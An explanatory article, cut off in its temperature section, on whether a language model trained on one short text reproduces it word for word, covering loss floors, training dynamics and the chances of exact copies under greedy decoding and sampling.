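# Would a language model trained on one short text reproduce it word for word?

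## Training, sampling and the question being asked

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word that could come next. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a widely used textbook, defines it in nearly the same way. To write, the program picks a next word according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, computes new probabilities for the longer text, and repeats. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are trained on trillions of words and write their replies this way.

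Suppose instead that someone trains a model on a single sentence or page and then has it generate text. Whether it reproduces the original word for word is the smallest case of a question that has already reached the courts. In December 2023 *The New York Times* sued OpenAI and attached a 127-page exhibit showing that GPT-4, given the opening sentences of the newspaper's articles, produced long parts of the rest verbatim. A commercial model has trained on so much text that the cause of any one copy is hard to trace, but most of that difficulty goes away with a single text.

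### How a model learns one sentence

Let the entire training data be the sentence "the ferry left the island at noon".

Software first cuts the sentence into tokens, the words or parts of words that a model reads and writes. English tokens are mostly whole words, but words in other languages are split more often. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a 12-word German title that becomes 27 tokens. The ferry sentence can count as seven tokens, one per word. A model's vocabulary, the fixed list of tokens it can output, usually has tens of thousands of entries or more.

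At each position the model takes in the prefix, meaning the tokens that come before the one it has to predict, and outputs a raw score for every token in the vocabulary. A formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. It raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides by the total:

p(token) = exp(score of that token) / sum of exp(score) over all tokens

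The results add up to 1. Because the exponential of any number is greater than zero, no token gets a probability of exactly 0, so no token gets exactly 1.

In an example with only five possible next words, a model's scores after "the ferry left the island at" might be 4 for "noon", 3 for "dawn", 2 for "night", 1 for "last" and 0 for "speed". The softmax then gives "noon" a probability of 0.636 and "dawn" 0.234, and the other three words share the remaining 0.13.

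The loss measures how wrong the model is during training. For one token, it is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. A probability of 0.636 gives a loss of 0.45, and a probability close to 1 gives a loss close to 0. A model with 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary and no preference among them gives each a probability of 1/50,000, for a loss of 10.8. Here are invented but plausible figures for the whole sentence partway through training. The first row is there because developers commonly put a start marker in front of a text so that the first word has a prefix too.

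| Prefix | Correct next token | Probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start marker) | the | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| the | ferry | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| the ferry | left | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| the ferry left | the | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| the ferry left the | island | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| the ferry left the island | at | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| the ferry left the island at | noon | 0.636 | 0.45 |

The summed loss, S, is 10.13. Dividing it by the number of tokens, N = 7, gives a mean of 1.45. Researchers normally report this mean as the training loss.

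Training changes the weights, the numbers inside the network that determine its scores. A small network has thousands of them and the largest have trillions. For each weight, the training program works out whether raising or lowering it would reduce the loss, then moves all the weights slightly in those directions. One such round is called a gradient step. Jurafsky and Martin compare the process to a parlour game in which one player guesses a hidden passage word by word and the other reveals the right word after each miss. The mathematician Claude Shannon devised the original version around 1950, using letters instead of words. In training, the correction is a change to the weights.

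An epoch is one full pass through the training data. When the data is one sentence, a single gradient step can cover an epoch, and a thousand epochs train the model on the same seven predictions a thousand times. With more data, an epoch takes more steps. *FictionalQA* (2025), a study that trained models on invented documents mixed with ordinary web text, focused on roughly the first 500 steps, which is well under five epochs.

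### Training supplies the true prefix, and generation does not

In the row for "island", the prefix is "the ferry left the", whatever the model would have written at the earlier positions. During training, the model always receives the true text up to the current position rather than its own predictions. This is called teacher forcing.

*Generalization in Generation* (2019) traces the use of the true prefix in training to the arithmetic of probability. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the true tokens before it. Training to raise the probability of the text therefore has to score each token against the true prefix.

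When the model writes, there is no true text to supply. It conditions each new token on its own earlier output, and this is free-running generation. (Some works, *Controllable AI* (2026) among them, use "free running" for a method of *training* on the model's own output, which is a different thing.)

Suppose the ferry model, writing on its own, produces "the ferry left the harbour". This prefix never occurred in training, so no gradient step directly trained the model on what should follow it. The model might recover and continue "at noon", or it might drift further from the text. Researchers call this mismatch between training and use exposure bias. To reduce it, Lamb, Goyal and colleagues (2016), in *Professor Forcing*, trained networks to behave alike in the two settings and got better samples, especially over long stretches. Researchers disagree about how much harm exposure bias does.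 *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) lists experiments on both sides, then measures the effect and finds that errors do accumulate, and that perplexity, a standard score computed from the loss, does not reflect this.

The dispute matters less than one might expect for an exact copy, meaning generated text that matches the training text token for token. Until the first wrong token, the model's output matches the training text so far, so the probabilities are the same as under teacher forcing. After the first wrong token, the copy has failed, whatever follows. The chance of an exact copy is therefore the product of the teacher-forced probabilities, provided that generation begins where the training text begins and samples from those probabilities unaltered.

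### From probabilities to words

A model outputs only probabilities, and a separate rule, the decoding method, uses them to pick a token. The table lists the five candidates for the token after "the ferry left the island at". Each column gives the probability of picking each candidate under one common decoding method.

| Next token | Greedy | Sampling, T = 1 | T = 0.5 | T = 2 | Top-k, k = 2 | Top-p, p = 0.9 |
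|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| noon | 1 | 0.636 | 0.865 | 0.429 | 0.731 | 0.665 |
| dawn | 0 | 0.234 | 0.117 | 0.260 | 0.269 | 0.245 |
| night | 0 | 0.086 | 0.016 | 0.158 | 0 | 0.090 |
| last | 0 | 0.032 | 0.002 | 0.096 | 0 | 0 |
| speed | 0 | 0.012 | under 0.001 | 0.058 | 0 | 0 |

**Greedy decoding** always takes the most probable token. It involves no chance, so the same model and prompt give the same text every time. It has a poor reputation for open-ended writing, as do related methods that search for the most probable continuation. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) used one such method, beam search, with OpenAI's GPT-2 Large, and the output kept repeating the name of a Mexican university.

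**Sampling** draws the next token at random according to the probabilities. With the scores above, "noon" comes up about 64 times in 100. Plain sampling has the opposite weakness, in that its text can become incoherent. Holtzman and colleagues attribute this to the tail of the distribution, tens of thousands of tokens that are each very unlikely but together carry enough probability to turn up regularly.

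**Temperature**, T, is a number that divides the scores before the softmax. A T below 1 sharpens the distribution, approaching greedy decoding as T approaches 0. A T above 1 flattens it towards an even spread. The order of the candidates stays the same at any temperature. In the table, halving T raises the probability of "noon" from 0.636 to 0.865, and doubling T lowers it to 0.429.

**Top-k sampling** keeps only the k most probable tokens, rescales their probabilities to add up to 1, and samples from them. *Hierarchical Neural Story Generation* (2018) used it with k = 10 to generate short stories, because fully random sampling can introduce very unlikely words, and the model's training data contained no such mistakes.

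**Top-p**, or nucleus sampling, comes from Holtzman and colleagues. It keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, then rescales those probabilities and samples from them. In the example, with p = 0.9, "noon" and "dawn" add up to only 0.870, so "night" is kept too. The size of the set depends on the distribution. If "noon" alone had probability 0.95, it would be the only token kept, and top-p would match greedy decoding at that step, whereas top-k with k = 2 would still give "dawn" a small chance.

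### Memorisation, overfitting and generalisation

Memorisation, overfitting and failure to generalise are different things, though people often treat them as one problem. Memorisation means that a model holds information about a particular training text beyond what general knowledge of the language would supply. Overfitting means that the loss on unseen text rises while the loss on the training text keeps falling. Generalisation means doing well on text that was not in the training data.

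Overfitting and verbatim reproduction often go together. In the *FictionalQA* experiments, the models overfitted rapidly, and as training continued they exactly reproduced the last 50 tokens of more and more of the training documents. The rate stayed near zero for invented documents that the researchers had kept out of training.

A model can memorise without overfitting. According to *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of Nucleus* (2024), Tirumala and colleagues found in 2022 that larger models memorise large portions of their training text with no sign of overfitting. *The Hyperfitting Phenomenon* (2024) cites cases of models that fit noisy training data perfectly and still do well on unseen data. Researchers call this "benign overfitting", though the loss on unseen data need not rise.

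A model can also overfit long before it can reproduce its training text. If we stopped training the ferry model when it had learned only that "the", "ferry" and "island" are common, it would already do worse on other texts than it did with random weights, because it would have taken probability away from all the other words. It still could not put the words of its sentence in order.

A model can also produce an exact copy of a text without having memorised it. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) gives examples from models whose developers had filtered the matching text out of the training data. Given a list of days and dates up to a Sunday in December, a model continued it correctly past Christmas, which doesn't require having memorised a calendar. Given the first American presidents with their years in office, it supplied the next ones.

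The Stanford AI Lab reports that Pythia 6.9B, an openly available model, completed a list of medical abbreviations exactly as it stood in a passage that occurs only once in its training data. A copy of the model saved before training reached the passage produced the same words, so the match did not show that the model had memorised the passage from a single exposure. The researchers conclude that a matching output proves little without a comparison model that never trained on the text. The comparison is trivial for a network that starts from random weights and trains on one sentence, because it outputs gibberish before training, but a model that already has a command of English could produce the text without having trained on it.

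### Two opposite intuitions

People who meet the question for the first time tend to land on one of two answers.

A model trained from random weights on a single text won't necessarily recite it, even though it has no other text to draw on. The network starts out spreading probability over the whole vocabulary. Each training step shifts probability gradually towards the text, but training can stop at any point along the way. The half-trained ferry model in the first table was trained on no other text, and it still gives "island" a probability of one in twenty.

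A model that picks words at random can still give an exact copy, because it picks them in proportion to their probabilities, and those can be as lopsided as training makes them. If "noon" had a probability of 0.999999, a random draw would miss it about once in a million tries. The other answer, that such a model will never give an exact copy except by a fluke, has some support from experience with large models. *How much do language models copy from their training data?* (2021) found that models rarely repeat runs of more than ten tokens from their training data, though it also found GPT-2 output that copied a passage of over 1,000 words from the training set.

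The softmax always gives some probability to other tokens, which the first intuition leaves out. The second intuition holds only if that probability is large, which depends on the model and the text.

### What the answer depends on

The question has no definite answer until someone fixes several conditions.

Training from scratch starts from random weights, so the model has to learn its vocabulary, grammar and word order from the one text. Fine-tuning starts from the weights of a model already trained on a large corpus. Before the first fine-tuning step, that model already gives a fluent English sentence a decent probability, but it could also produce many other sentences instead.

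The answer also depends on the **final training loss**, because a model "trained on one text" may have taken three gradient steps or ten thousand.

Length matters because the training loss is a mean over tokens, while an exact copy needs every token to be right. If a 7-token text and a 700-token text have the same mean loss, the longer text's summed loss is a hundred times greater.

With the same weights, the decoding method can affect whether a model reproduces the text. Greedy decoding reproduces it if the correct token ranks first at every step. Sampling can pick a wrong token even when the correct one ranks first, and the risk grows with the combined probability of the other tokens the sampling rule allows.

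The last factor is the **prompt**. A start marker or the opening words of the text give the model a prefix from its training. An unrelated question does not, and training on one text does little to determine how the model responds to it. In the Stanford AI Lab post, researchers took a model that could recite Shakespeare's first sonnet and applied "unlearning", a procedure meant to remove a text from a trained model. The model then continued the first three lines with different text, but when given a longer piece of the poem, it continued with Shakespeare's own words.

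## Theory: how low the training loss on a single text can go

A model's training loss can get arbitrarily close to zero only if no prefix in the text is followed by two different tokens. A single text meets this condition if the model always reads from the beginning, because the prefix is longer at each position and so no two prefixes are the same. The ferry sentence contains "the" twice, but the prefixes ending there are "the" and "the ferry left the". The model can therefore give "ferry" a probability near 1 after the first prefix and "island" a probability near 1 after the second.

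In general, the lowest possible loss is the entropy of the next token given its prefix, meaning the average uncertainty that remains once the prefix is known (Thrampoulidis, 2024, *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models*). If each prefix has only one next token, the entropy is zero. Thrampoulidis considers that case essentially improbable in practical language modelling, because the same short context recurs in a vast corpus with different words after it. But a single text read from its start always meets this condition, because each prefix occurs only once.

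### A text that puts a floor under the loss

Suppose a model receives only the previous token and is trained on "the cat sat on the mat". With the first "the" as the prompt, it makes five predictions. In this text, "cat", "sat" and "on" are each followed by only one word, but "the" is followed once by "cat" and once by "mat". The model gets the same input after each "the", so it has to output the same probabilities both times.

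If the model gives "cat" a probability of p, it can give "mat" at most 1 − p, so the combined loss on the two predictions is at least −ln p − ln(1 − p). That sum is smallest at p = 1/2, where it equals 2 ln 2, or about 1.386. Favouring either word raises it; with a probability of 0.9 for "cat", for example, it is 2.41. The lowest possible average loss over the five predictions is therefore 1.386 / 5, or about 0.28, however large the network is or however long it trains.

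A model that reaches this floor copies the text badly. When sampling, it picks "cat" after the first "the" half the time, continues with "sat on the", and then picks "mat" half the time, so it reproduces the sentence in one run out of four. Half of all runs give "the mat", and the remaining quarter begin "the cat sat on the cat". Greedy decoding never reproduces the sentence, because it always picks the same word after "the", while the sentence needs "cat" the first time and "mat" the second. If "cat" is even slightly more probable, the output repeats "the cat sat on" indefinitely.

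Something like this seems to have happened to a user of Hugging Face's forum, who asked in *Create a simple and reproducable training process for a GPT-like model?* about a model trained on many repetitions of "Hello World!". The loss was low, but the model wrote things like "Hellorlorlorld!" and "Held!". Every pair of neighbouring characters in those strings also occurs in "Hello World!", as expected if the model in effect uses only the previous character to predict the next. In that text "l" comes before "l", "o" and "d", and "o" comes before a space and "r", so the lowest loss such a model can reach is 0.39 per character. That is well below the 2.2 for a uniform guess among the nine characters, but the model would still get from "H" to the exclamation mark correctly only once in 108 tries on average.

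The lowest loss a model can reach on a single text, when it predicts each symbol from at most k previous symbols, is known in data compression as the k-th order empirical entropy. *Compressed Text Indexes* (2007) explains that this entropy is defined for any single finite string, with no assumption about the string's source. A theorem in *Large Alphabets and Incompressibility* shows that no process that conditions on at most k previous symbols can give the string a higher probability than this entropy allows. The limit therefore depends only on the text and the context length. *Empirical entropy in context* (2007) uses the string TORONTO as an example. With one previous letter, an O can be followed by R or N. With two or more previous letters, the next letter is always determined, so the entropy is zero.

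In the cat sentence, too, two tokens of context distinguish "on the" from the "the" that opens the sentence, so the floor on the loss drops to zero. In general, the context must be longer than the longest passage that repeats with a different continuation. If a song has a 40-token chorus, the model needs at least 41 tokens of context to predict which verse comes next.

### Random windows bring part of the floor back

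Many training programs cut fixed-length windows from random places in the text, and the model predicts each token from only the earlier tokens in its window. The first predictions in every window therefore have very little context, even if the model can handle thousands of tokens.

The ferry sentence has four windows of four tokens: "the ferry left the", "ferry left the island", "left the island at" and "the island at noon". Each window contains three predictions, for a total of twelve. Two windows start with "the", followed by "ferry" in one and "island" in the other. The model numbers positions from the start of the window, so its input is identical in both when it predicts the second token.

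| What the model receives | Predictions | Unavoidable summed loss | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| One previous token | 6 | 1.386 | 0.23 |
| Windows of four tokens | 12 | 1.386 | 0.12 |
| The sentence from its first token | 6 | 0 | 0 |

Longer windows lower the loss floor. *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (2025) defines the expected next-token entropy separately for each position in the context, and the floor for a window is the average of those values. In a 256-token window cut from one text, usually only the first few positions contribute. If their entropies add up to 4, the floor is 4/256, or about 0.016.

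When training uses random windows, a loss that levels off slightly above zero doesn't show that the model has failed to memorise the text. In the ferry example, every continuation after "the ferry" is certain, so a two-word prompt can be enough to get the rest of the sentence exactly. If the prompt is only "the", half of the samples continue with "island".

### Is there room in the network?

The text determines the lowest possible training loss, and a network needs enough capacity to reach it. With a vocabulary of 50,000, specifying one token takes at most log₂(50,000), or 15.6 bits, so a 1,000-token text takes at most 15,600 bits. A model with one million parameters has far more parameters than that. Ordinary prose needs even fewer bits, because much of it is predictable.

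Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured capacity by training GPT-style models on random strings, which contain nothing to generalise and can only be memorised. A model with 1.06 million parameters stored between 3.75 and 4.02 million bits, depending on numerical precision, roughly in line with their overall estimate of 3.6 bits per parameter. The 1,000-token text would take up less than 0.5% of that.

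Counting bits is a better guide here than counting parameters with the result in *Next-token prediction capacity*, which covers a harder case. Madden, Fox and Thrampoulidis (2024) proved that for a one-layer transformer to match arbitrary next-token probabilities, the number of parameters it needs is, up to a constant factor, the number of distinct prefixes times the vocabulary size. For 1,000 prefixes and 50,000 tokens, that comes to about 50 million, fifty times as many as a one-million-parameter model has. But that result allows every prefix its own arbitrary list of 50,000 probabilities. In a single text, each prefix has one right next token, and the network only needs to score it far above the others.

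Even if a model has enough capacity to fit a text, training still has to find the right weights. Madden and colleagues tested this too, and their transformer's training loss reached the entropy floor when the model was about the minimum size their theorem allows.

### Why the loss approaches zero and never gets there

The loss on one token depends on a single number, the margin m: the correct token's score minus the logarithm of the summed exponentials of all the other scores. In these terms the loss is

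loss = ln(1 + e^(−m))

Only an infinite margin would make this zero, and finite weights give finite scores.

Once the correct token ranks first at every position, training can still lower the loss by multiplying all the scores by the same number above 1, which doesn't change any ranking. A temperature below 1 has the same effect on the probabilities when the model generates text. In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on arithmetic with remainders, such as adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by 113. After the networks reached 100% training accuracy, the gradient lined up strongly with the direction that only scales up the scores, so later training largely made the networks more confident in answers they already had right.

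A program can nevertheless compute a loss of exactly zero because of rounding. Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, show that in 32-bit arithmetic the standard formula rounds the loss to zero once the margin passes about 16.6. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in machine learning, this happens at about 5.5, where the true loss is still 0.004. The rounding also sets the gradient for the correct token to zero but leaves the gradients for the wrong tokens nonzero. With adaptive optimisers such as Adam, which most language-model training uses, this mismatch can cause sudden spikes in the loss long after the model has learned its data.

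Barron and colleagues rewrite the formula to avoid the problem, and say that margins this extreme are uncommon in standard large-scale training. They should be more common when training on one short text. Prieto and colleagues found that the rounding set in earlier when their networks had fewer training examples.

### How fast it falls

The speed at which the loss approaches zero can be worked out for a toy model with one weight, equal to the margin m. The slope of the loss is the probability that the model still gives to wrong tokens, which is about e^(−m) when m is large. Gradient descent takes steps in proportion to the slope, so with a learning rate of 1 each step adds about e^(−m) to m, which raises e^m by about 1. After t steps e^m is about t, so the margin is about ln t and the loss is about 1/t, which means that cutting the loss tenfold takes about ten times as many steps.

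In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017), Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues proved that the same rate holds much more widely. Their model is linear, so each score is a weighted sum of fixed input features. They assume that the data are separable, meaning some set of weights gets every training example right, and that gradient descent uses all the data at every step with a small enough fixed learning rate. The loss must also have an exponential tail, as the usual cross-entropy loss does. Under those conditions the loss after t steps is O(1/t), or at most a constant divided by t, while the size of the weights grows as the logarithm of t. Their proof also shows that the slope is never zero at any finite weights, because moving further in a direction that gets every example right always lowers the loss.

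Thrampoulidis extended the result to next-token prediction, including texts with recurring prefixes, for a model that trains only its output layer. Gradient descent still drives the loss towards the floor, and the weights still grow without limit. In the one-token "cat sat" model, the scores for "cat" and "mat" after "the" would end up equal, and the gap between those scores and every other word's would keep widening.

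#### Does this hold for Adam?

Adam divides each weight's gradient by a running average of its recent size. As the gradient shrinks, the divisor shrinks too, so the steps stay roughly the same length and the margin grows steadily. Under gradient descent, the margin would grow more and more slowly. The table compares the two methods in the one-weight model. The last column shows an idealised Adam whose steps are always 0.1. The margin grows more slowly with real Adam because its running average still contains the larger gradients of earlier steps.

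| Margin | Probability of correct token | Loss | Steps, gradient descent | Steps of constant size 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 | 0.909 | 0.1 | about 10 | 23 |
| 4.6 | 0.990 | 0.01 | about 100 | 46 |
| 6.9 | 0.999 | 0.001 | about 1,000 | 69 |
| 9.2 | 0.9999 | 0.0001 | about 10,000 | 92 |

*The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (Zhang, Zou and Cao, 2024) proves the theorem behind the last column. When Adam trains a linear model to sort separable data into two classes, the loss eventually falls exponentially in the sum of the learning rates used so far. If the learning rate shrinks in proportion to 1/t, that sum grows only as the logarithm of t, so the loss again falls as a power of t.

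Zhang and colleagues leave out ε, a small constant that Adam adds to its divisor to avoid dividing by zero. *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* (Fan and Szepesvári, 2026) includes it. At first, Adam's steps depend almost entirely on the sign of the gradient. Once the gradients are small compared with ε, Adam behaves like ordinary gradient descent. At the default ε of 10⁻⁸, this slower phase starts when the loss is around 10⁻⁸, far lower than a model needs to reproduce a text word for word.

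Both analyses assume that every step uses all the data. This is true if the program trains on the whole text at each step, but not if it samples random windows. According to *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025), Adam can head toward different weights when it trains on one example at a time instead of all the data at once. This affects which of the many perfect fits the training approaches, but has little effect on how low the loss gets.

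#### And for transformers?

A transformer isn't linear, so none of these theorems covers it directly. Soudry and colleagues point out that the theorem applies to a network's last layer if the lower layers settle and give it inputs it can separate, because the last layer is then a linear model. *How Transformers Learn Regular Language Recognition* (2025) proves that something close to this happens in a simple transformer, with an attention layer feeding a linear one. The attention layer first makes the data separable and then hardly changes, and the loss falls as O(1/t) while the linear layer's weights grow. However, that network classifies strings and is much simpler than a practical language model. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (2025) covers deep networks with residual connections, which transformers also have. It shows that the margin, measured relative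 to the size of the weights, keeps growing almost without interruption, but the result requires the network to have already separated the data strongly.

We can apply the theorems with some confidence to the late part of a transformer's training. Once the model ranks the correct next token first at every position in its text, the loss should keep falling and the weights should keep growing. The theorems give little information about how long the model takes to reach that point from random weights.

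The exact rate is only a rough guide. Soudry and colleagues trained a convolutional network, a type used for images, on the CIFAR-10 photographs, and describe its training loss as falling approximately as 1/t. The loss they report fell faster, from 0.1 after 50 epochs to 0.002 after 400 and 0.00003 after 4,000. The last tenfold increase in training cut the loss by a factor of nearly 70, whereas 1/t would give a factor of 10.

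### What holds the loss up

In practice, most training runs include something that keeps the loss from getting as close to its floor as it could in theory. The most common is weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. A lower loss needs larger scores, so the weights stop growing when the shrinkage cancels the gradient's push to increase them. Thrampoulidis studies a similar constraint, a hard cap on the size of the weights. The best model under the cap always reaches it, and its loss always stays above the floor. In the one-weight model trained by gradient descent, a weight decay of 0.01 stops the margin at about 3.4 and the loss at about 0.034. With a weight decay of 0.0001, the loss stops at about 0.0007.

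The optimiser changes these numbers a lot. Language models are usually trained with AdamW, a version of Adam that applies weight decay separately from the gradient. Barron and colleagues derive that under AdamW the margin stops growing at about ln(1/ε). At the default ε this is 18.4, which corresponds to a loss of roughly 10⁻⁸. In their small transformers, trained on addition with remainders, the margin levelled off at 17.9. This kind of weight decay hardly interferes with memorising a text, as long as the model can fit the text at all. Very strong decay could prevent a fit, because the same equation limits each weight to 1/λ, where λ is the decay strength.

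Dropout switches off a random fraction of the network's units at every training step. On some steps, these include the units that distinguish two similar prefixes. The model then can't determine which token comes next, like the one-token model after "the", and a very confident wrong prediction would give a high loss. The training loss therefore settles above zero. It also overstates how badly the finished model will do, because programs normally turn dropout off for generation. Some people leave dropout on even when training on a single text, for experimental reasons.

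Early stopping ends training when the loss on held-out text stops improving. With one training text, this happens almost immediately. Even with the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, the held-out loss in Soudry and colleagues' table is lowest at epoch 50, the first one listed, when the training loss was still 0.1. By epoch 4,000 the held-out loss had more than doubled, from 0.52 to 1.18, although the share of held-out images the network misclassified had fallen from 12.4% to 8.9%. The loss rose because the weights kept growing, which increased the loss on each remaining mistake. Stopping at epoch 50 would have left the training loss thousands of times higher than its final value.

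Label smoothing changes the training target, which is normally a probability of 1 for the correct token. With smoothing of 0.1, the target is about 0.9 for the correct token, and the other 0.1 is spread evenly over the whole vocabulary. The best possible model then gives the correct token a probability of about 0.9, which is an ordinary loss of 0.105. With a vocabulary of 50,000, the smoothed loss that the training program reports can't go below about 1.41, even for a model that has learned the text perfectly. Training also no longer pushes the scores towards infinity, because the ideal gap between the correct token's score and each of the others is 13.0. Greedy decoding can still reproduce the text, but plain sampling has a one-in-ten chance of picking a wrong token at each step.

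## Calculation: how length, temperature and decoding method decide whether the copy is exact

A network's loss on its one text can get very close to zero, but some probability always stays on wrong tokens. The chance that this causes an error in the copy depends on how many tokens the model has to get right in a row and how it picks each one.

### The chance of an exact copy

For a model that samples at temperature 1 from the start of the text, the chance of an exact copy is the product of the teacher-forced probabilities. Each of these equals e raised to minus that token's loss, and multiplying powers of e adds their exponents, which leaves only the summed loss:

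P(exact copy) = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N = e^(−S)

For the half-trained ferry model, S was 10.13, and e^(−10.13) is about 0.00004, so the model would write its training sentence about once in 25,000 samples.

The next table gives the chance for longer texts, on the assumption that every correct token has the same probability.

| Probability of each correct token | Loss per token | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
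|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.105 | 0.00003 | 2 × 10⁻⁴⁶ | 3 × 10⁻⁴⁵⁸ |
| 0.99 | 0.0101 | 0.37 | 0.00004 | 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| 0.999 | 0.0010 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.00005 |
| 0.9999 | 0.0001 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 |

A model that gives each correct token a probability of 0.99 copies a 100-token text in 37% of samples and a 1,000-token text in about 0.004%. To keep the same chance on a text ten times as long, the loss per token has to fall tenfold. In the one-weight model of the previous section, a tenfold drop took ten times as many steps under gradient descent but only 23 more steps under the idealised Adam. With Adam, a longer text may therefore need little extra training once the model ranks every correct token first.

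The top row of the table also describes the best possible model trained with label smoothing of 0.1. That model has learned the text perfectly, but it would reproduce a 100-token text only about once in 38,000 samples.

These chances can be calculated without generating thousands of samples. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, ran each passage through the model once and added up the log probabilities of the actual next tokens. To check this method, they used Pythia 6.9B to generate 1,000 continuations for each of 250 Wikipedia passages, and the sampled results matched the calculated ones.

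The S in the formula has to come from the finished model, run on the text from its beginning with dropout off. The loss in a training log can be higher, because dropout and random windows both raise it.

### When greedy decoding must copy the text

Greedy decoding produces any particular text with a probability of either 0 or 1. If S is below ln 2 (about 0.693), it reproduces the training text with probability 1.

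No token's loss can be negative, so no single loss can exceed the total loss, S. If S is below ln 2, each token's loss is also below ln 2, and each correct token has a probability above e^(−ln 2), which is one half. The other tokens together have less than half, so none of them can outrank the correct one. Greedy decoding therefore gets the first token right. The model then has the true prefix for the second token, so it gets that right too, and the same reasoning applies to every later token.

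If sampling at temperature 1 gives an exact copy more than half the time, greedy decoding gives one every time. Sampling does so when the mean loss is below 0.0069 for a 100-token text, or below 0.00069 for a 1,000-token text.

A limit higher than ln 2 (about 0.693) would not guarantee an exact copy under greedy decoding. If a model is virtually certain of every token except one, where the correct token has a probability of 0.499 and a rival has 0.501, S is 0.695, and greedy decoding picks the rival.

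Greedy decoding still copies many texts above the limit correctly, because the correct token only needs a higher probability than any other single token. If a model gives every token of a 100-token text a probability of 0.6, S is 51. Sampling would copy the text about 7 times in 10²³ tries, while greedy decoding would copy it every time. The correct token can rank first with a probability well under one half if several other tokens split the rest.

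S also limits how many tokens greedy decoding can get wrong when the model is given the true prefix at every step. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) proved that if a whole text has a probability of at least τ, at most ln τ / ln α of its tokens have a probability of α or less. Setting α to one half makes this limit S / ln 2. A 50-token passage that sampling reproduces once in 1,000 tries has an S of 6.9, so at most nine of its tokens have a probability of one half or less. Each of the other tokens, at least 41, has a probability above one half, so it ranks first and greedy decoding picks it.

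#### A low average can hide a wrong token

A 1,000-token text with an S of 7.0 has a mean loss of 0.007. One model could have this loss by giving every correct token a probability of 0.993, in which case greedy decoding copies the whole text. Another could give 997 of the correct tokens a probability of 0.9999 and the other three a probability of 0.1, with one wrong token getting nearly all of the remaining 0.9 each time. Greedy decoding would then pick the wrong token at the first of those three positions.

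Sampling gives an exact copy with the same probability from either model, about one in 1,100. The mean loss doesn't distinguish the two models, and in practice errors tend to cluster. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) describes a direct check, which takes one pass through the text and counts the positions where the actual next token is the model's top choice. If the count equals the length of the text, greedy decoding will reproduce the text.

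### Texts that greedy decoding misses

Hayes and colleagues found a passage that fails this check at only one position. They prompted Pythia 12B with the first 50 tokens of a text from its training data and compared the output with the next 50. The correct token ranked first at each of the first 36 positions. At the 37th it ranked second, so greedy decoding chose a different token and its output continued to diverge from the text. When the model was given the true prefix, the correct token ranked first at each of the remaining 13 positions. Sampling from the 40 most probable tokens at each step had a 16.2% chance of producing all 50 tokens correctly.

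Some of these misses are small factual errors. The training text in another of their examples is a short encyclopedia entry on a Japanese handball player who competed in the 1988 Summer Olympics. Greedy decoding gave the year as 1984, both in the entry and in the list of categories at the end. Sampling had a 9.1% probability of producing the correct text.

Greedy decoding can miss the most probable text of a given length because it chooses each token without considering how that choice affects the probabilities of later ones. In a four-step example in the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), the greedy sequence has a probability of 0.048, but taking the second most probable token at step two leads to a more probable sequence. Beam search avoids some of these mistakes by keeping several of the most probable partial texts at each step.

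#### Trying more than once

A single sample misses the text with probability 1 − P, where P is the chance of an exact copy. If n samples are independent, all of them miss with probability (1 − P)^n, so

P(at least one exact copy in n samples) = 1 − (1 − P)^n

Hayes and colleagues rearrange this to find the number of samples that gives a chosen chance c of success:

n ≥ ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − P)

For the passage with P = 16.2%, four samples give a better than even chance of at least one exact copy, and 14 give at least a 90% chance. For the 1,000-token text in the table, where each token has a probability of 0.99, an even chance takes about 16,000 samples and a 90% chance takes about 53,000.

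Whether sampling or greedy decoding copies more therefore depends on the number of attempts. Hayes and colleagues compared the two on 10,000 emails from the training data of Pythia 2.8B, again using 50-token prompts and 50-token continuations. Greedy decoding reproduced 1.3% of the continuations. With sampling from the top 40 tokens, it took more than 17 attempts per email before 1.3% of the continuations had an even chance of appearing. With unlimited attempts, sampling could reproduce 9.04%. It could never produce the rest because each contained at least one token outside the model's top 40.

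Given enough attempts, a model can also produce a text it never trained on. In a test of 10,000 emails from outside the training data, only 0.3% had a 90% chance of appearing after 500,000 samples each, compared with 4.4% of the training emails.

A model can also memorise a text that no one will ever see it write. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, compared passages from books in the training data of Llama 3.1 70B with matched text that the model had not trained on. For some books, a 50-token passage with a probability as low as 10⁻²⁷ still counted as memorised. That is a geometric mean probability of about 0.29 per token, far above chance, but nobody could run the roughly 10²⁷ samples needed to get the passage.

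### Temperature

Dividing the scores by a temperature T has the same effect as raising every probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to 1:

new p = p^(1/T) / (sum of q^(1/T) over all tokens q)

The effect of this on a correct token depends on how the other tokens share the remaining probability. Suppose the correct token has a probability of 0.99. The remaining 0.01 could all belong to one other token, or 50,000 tokens could share it equally, with 0.0000002 each.

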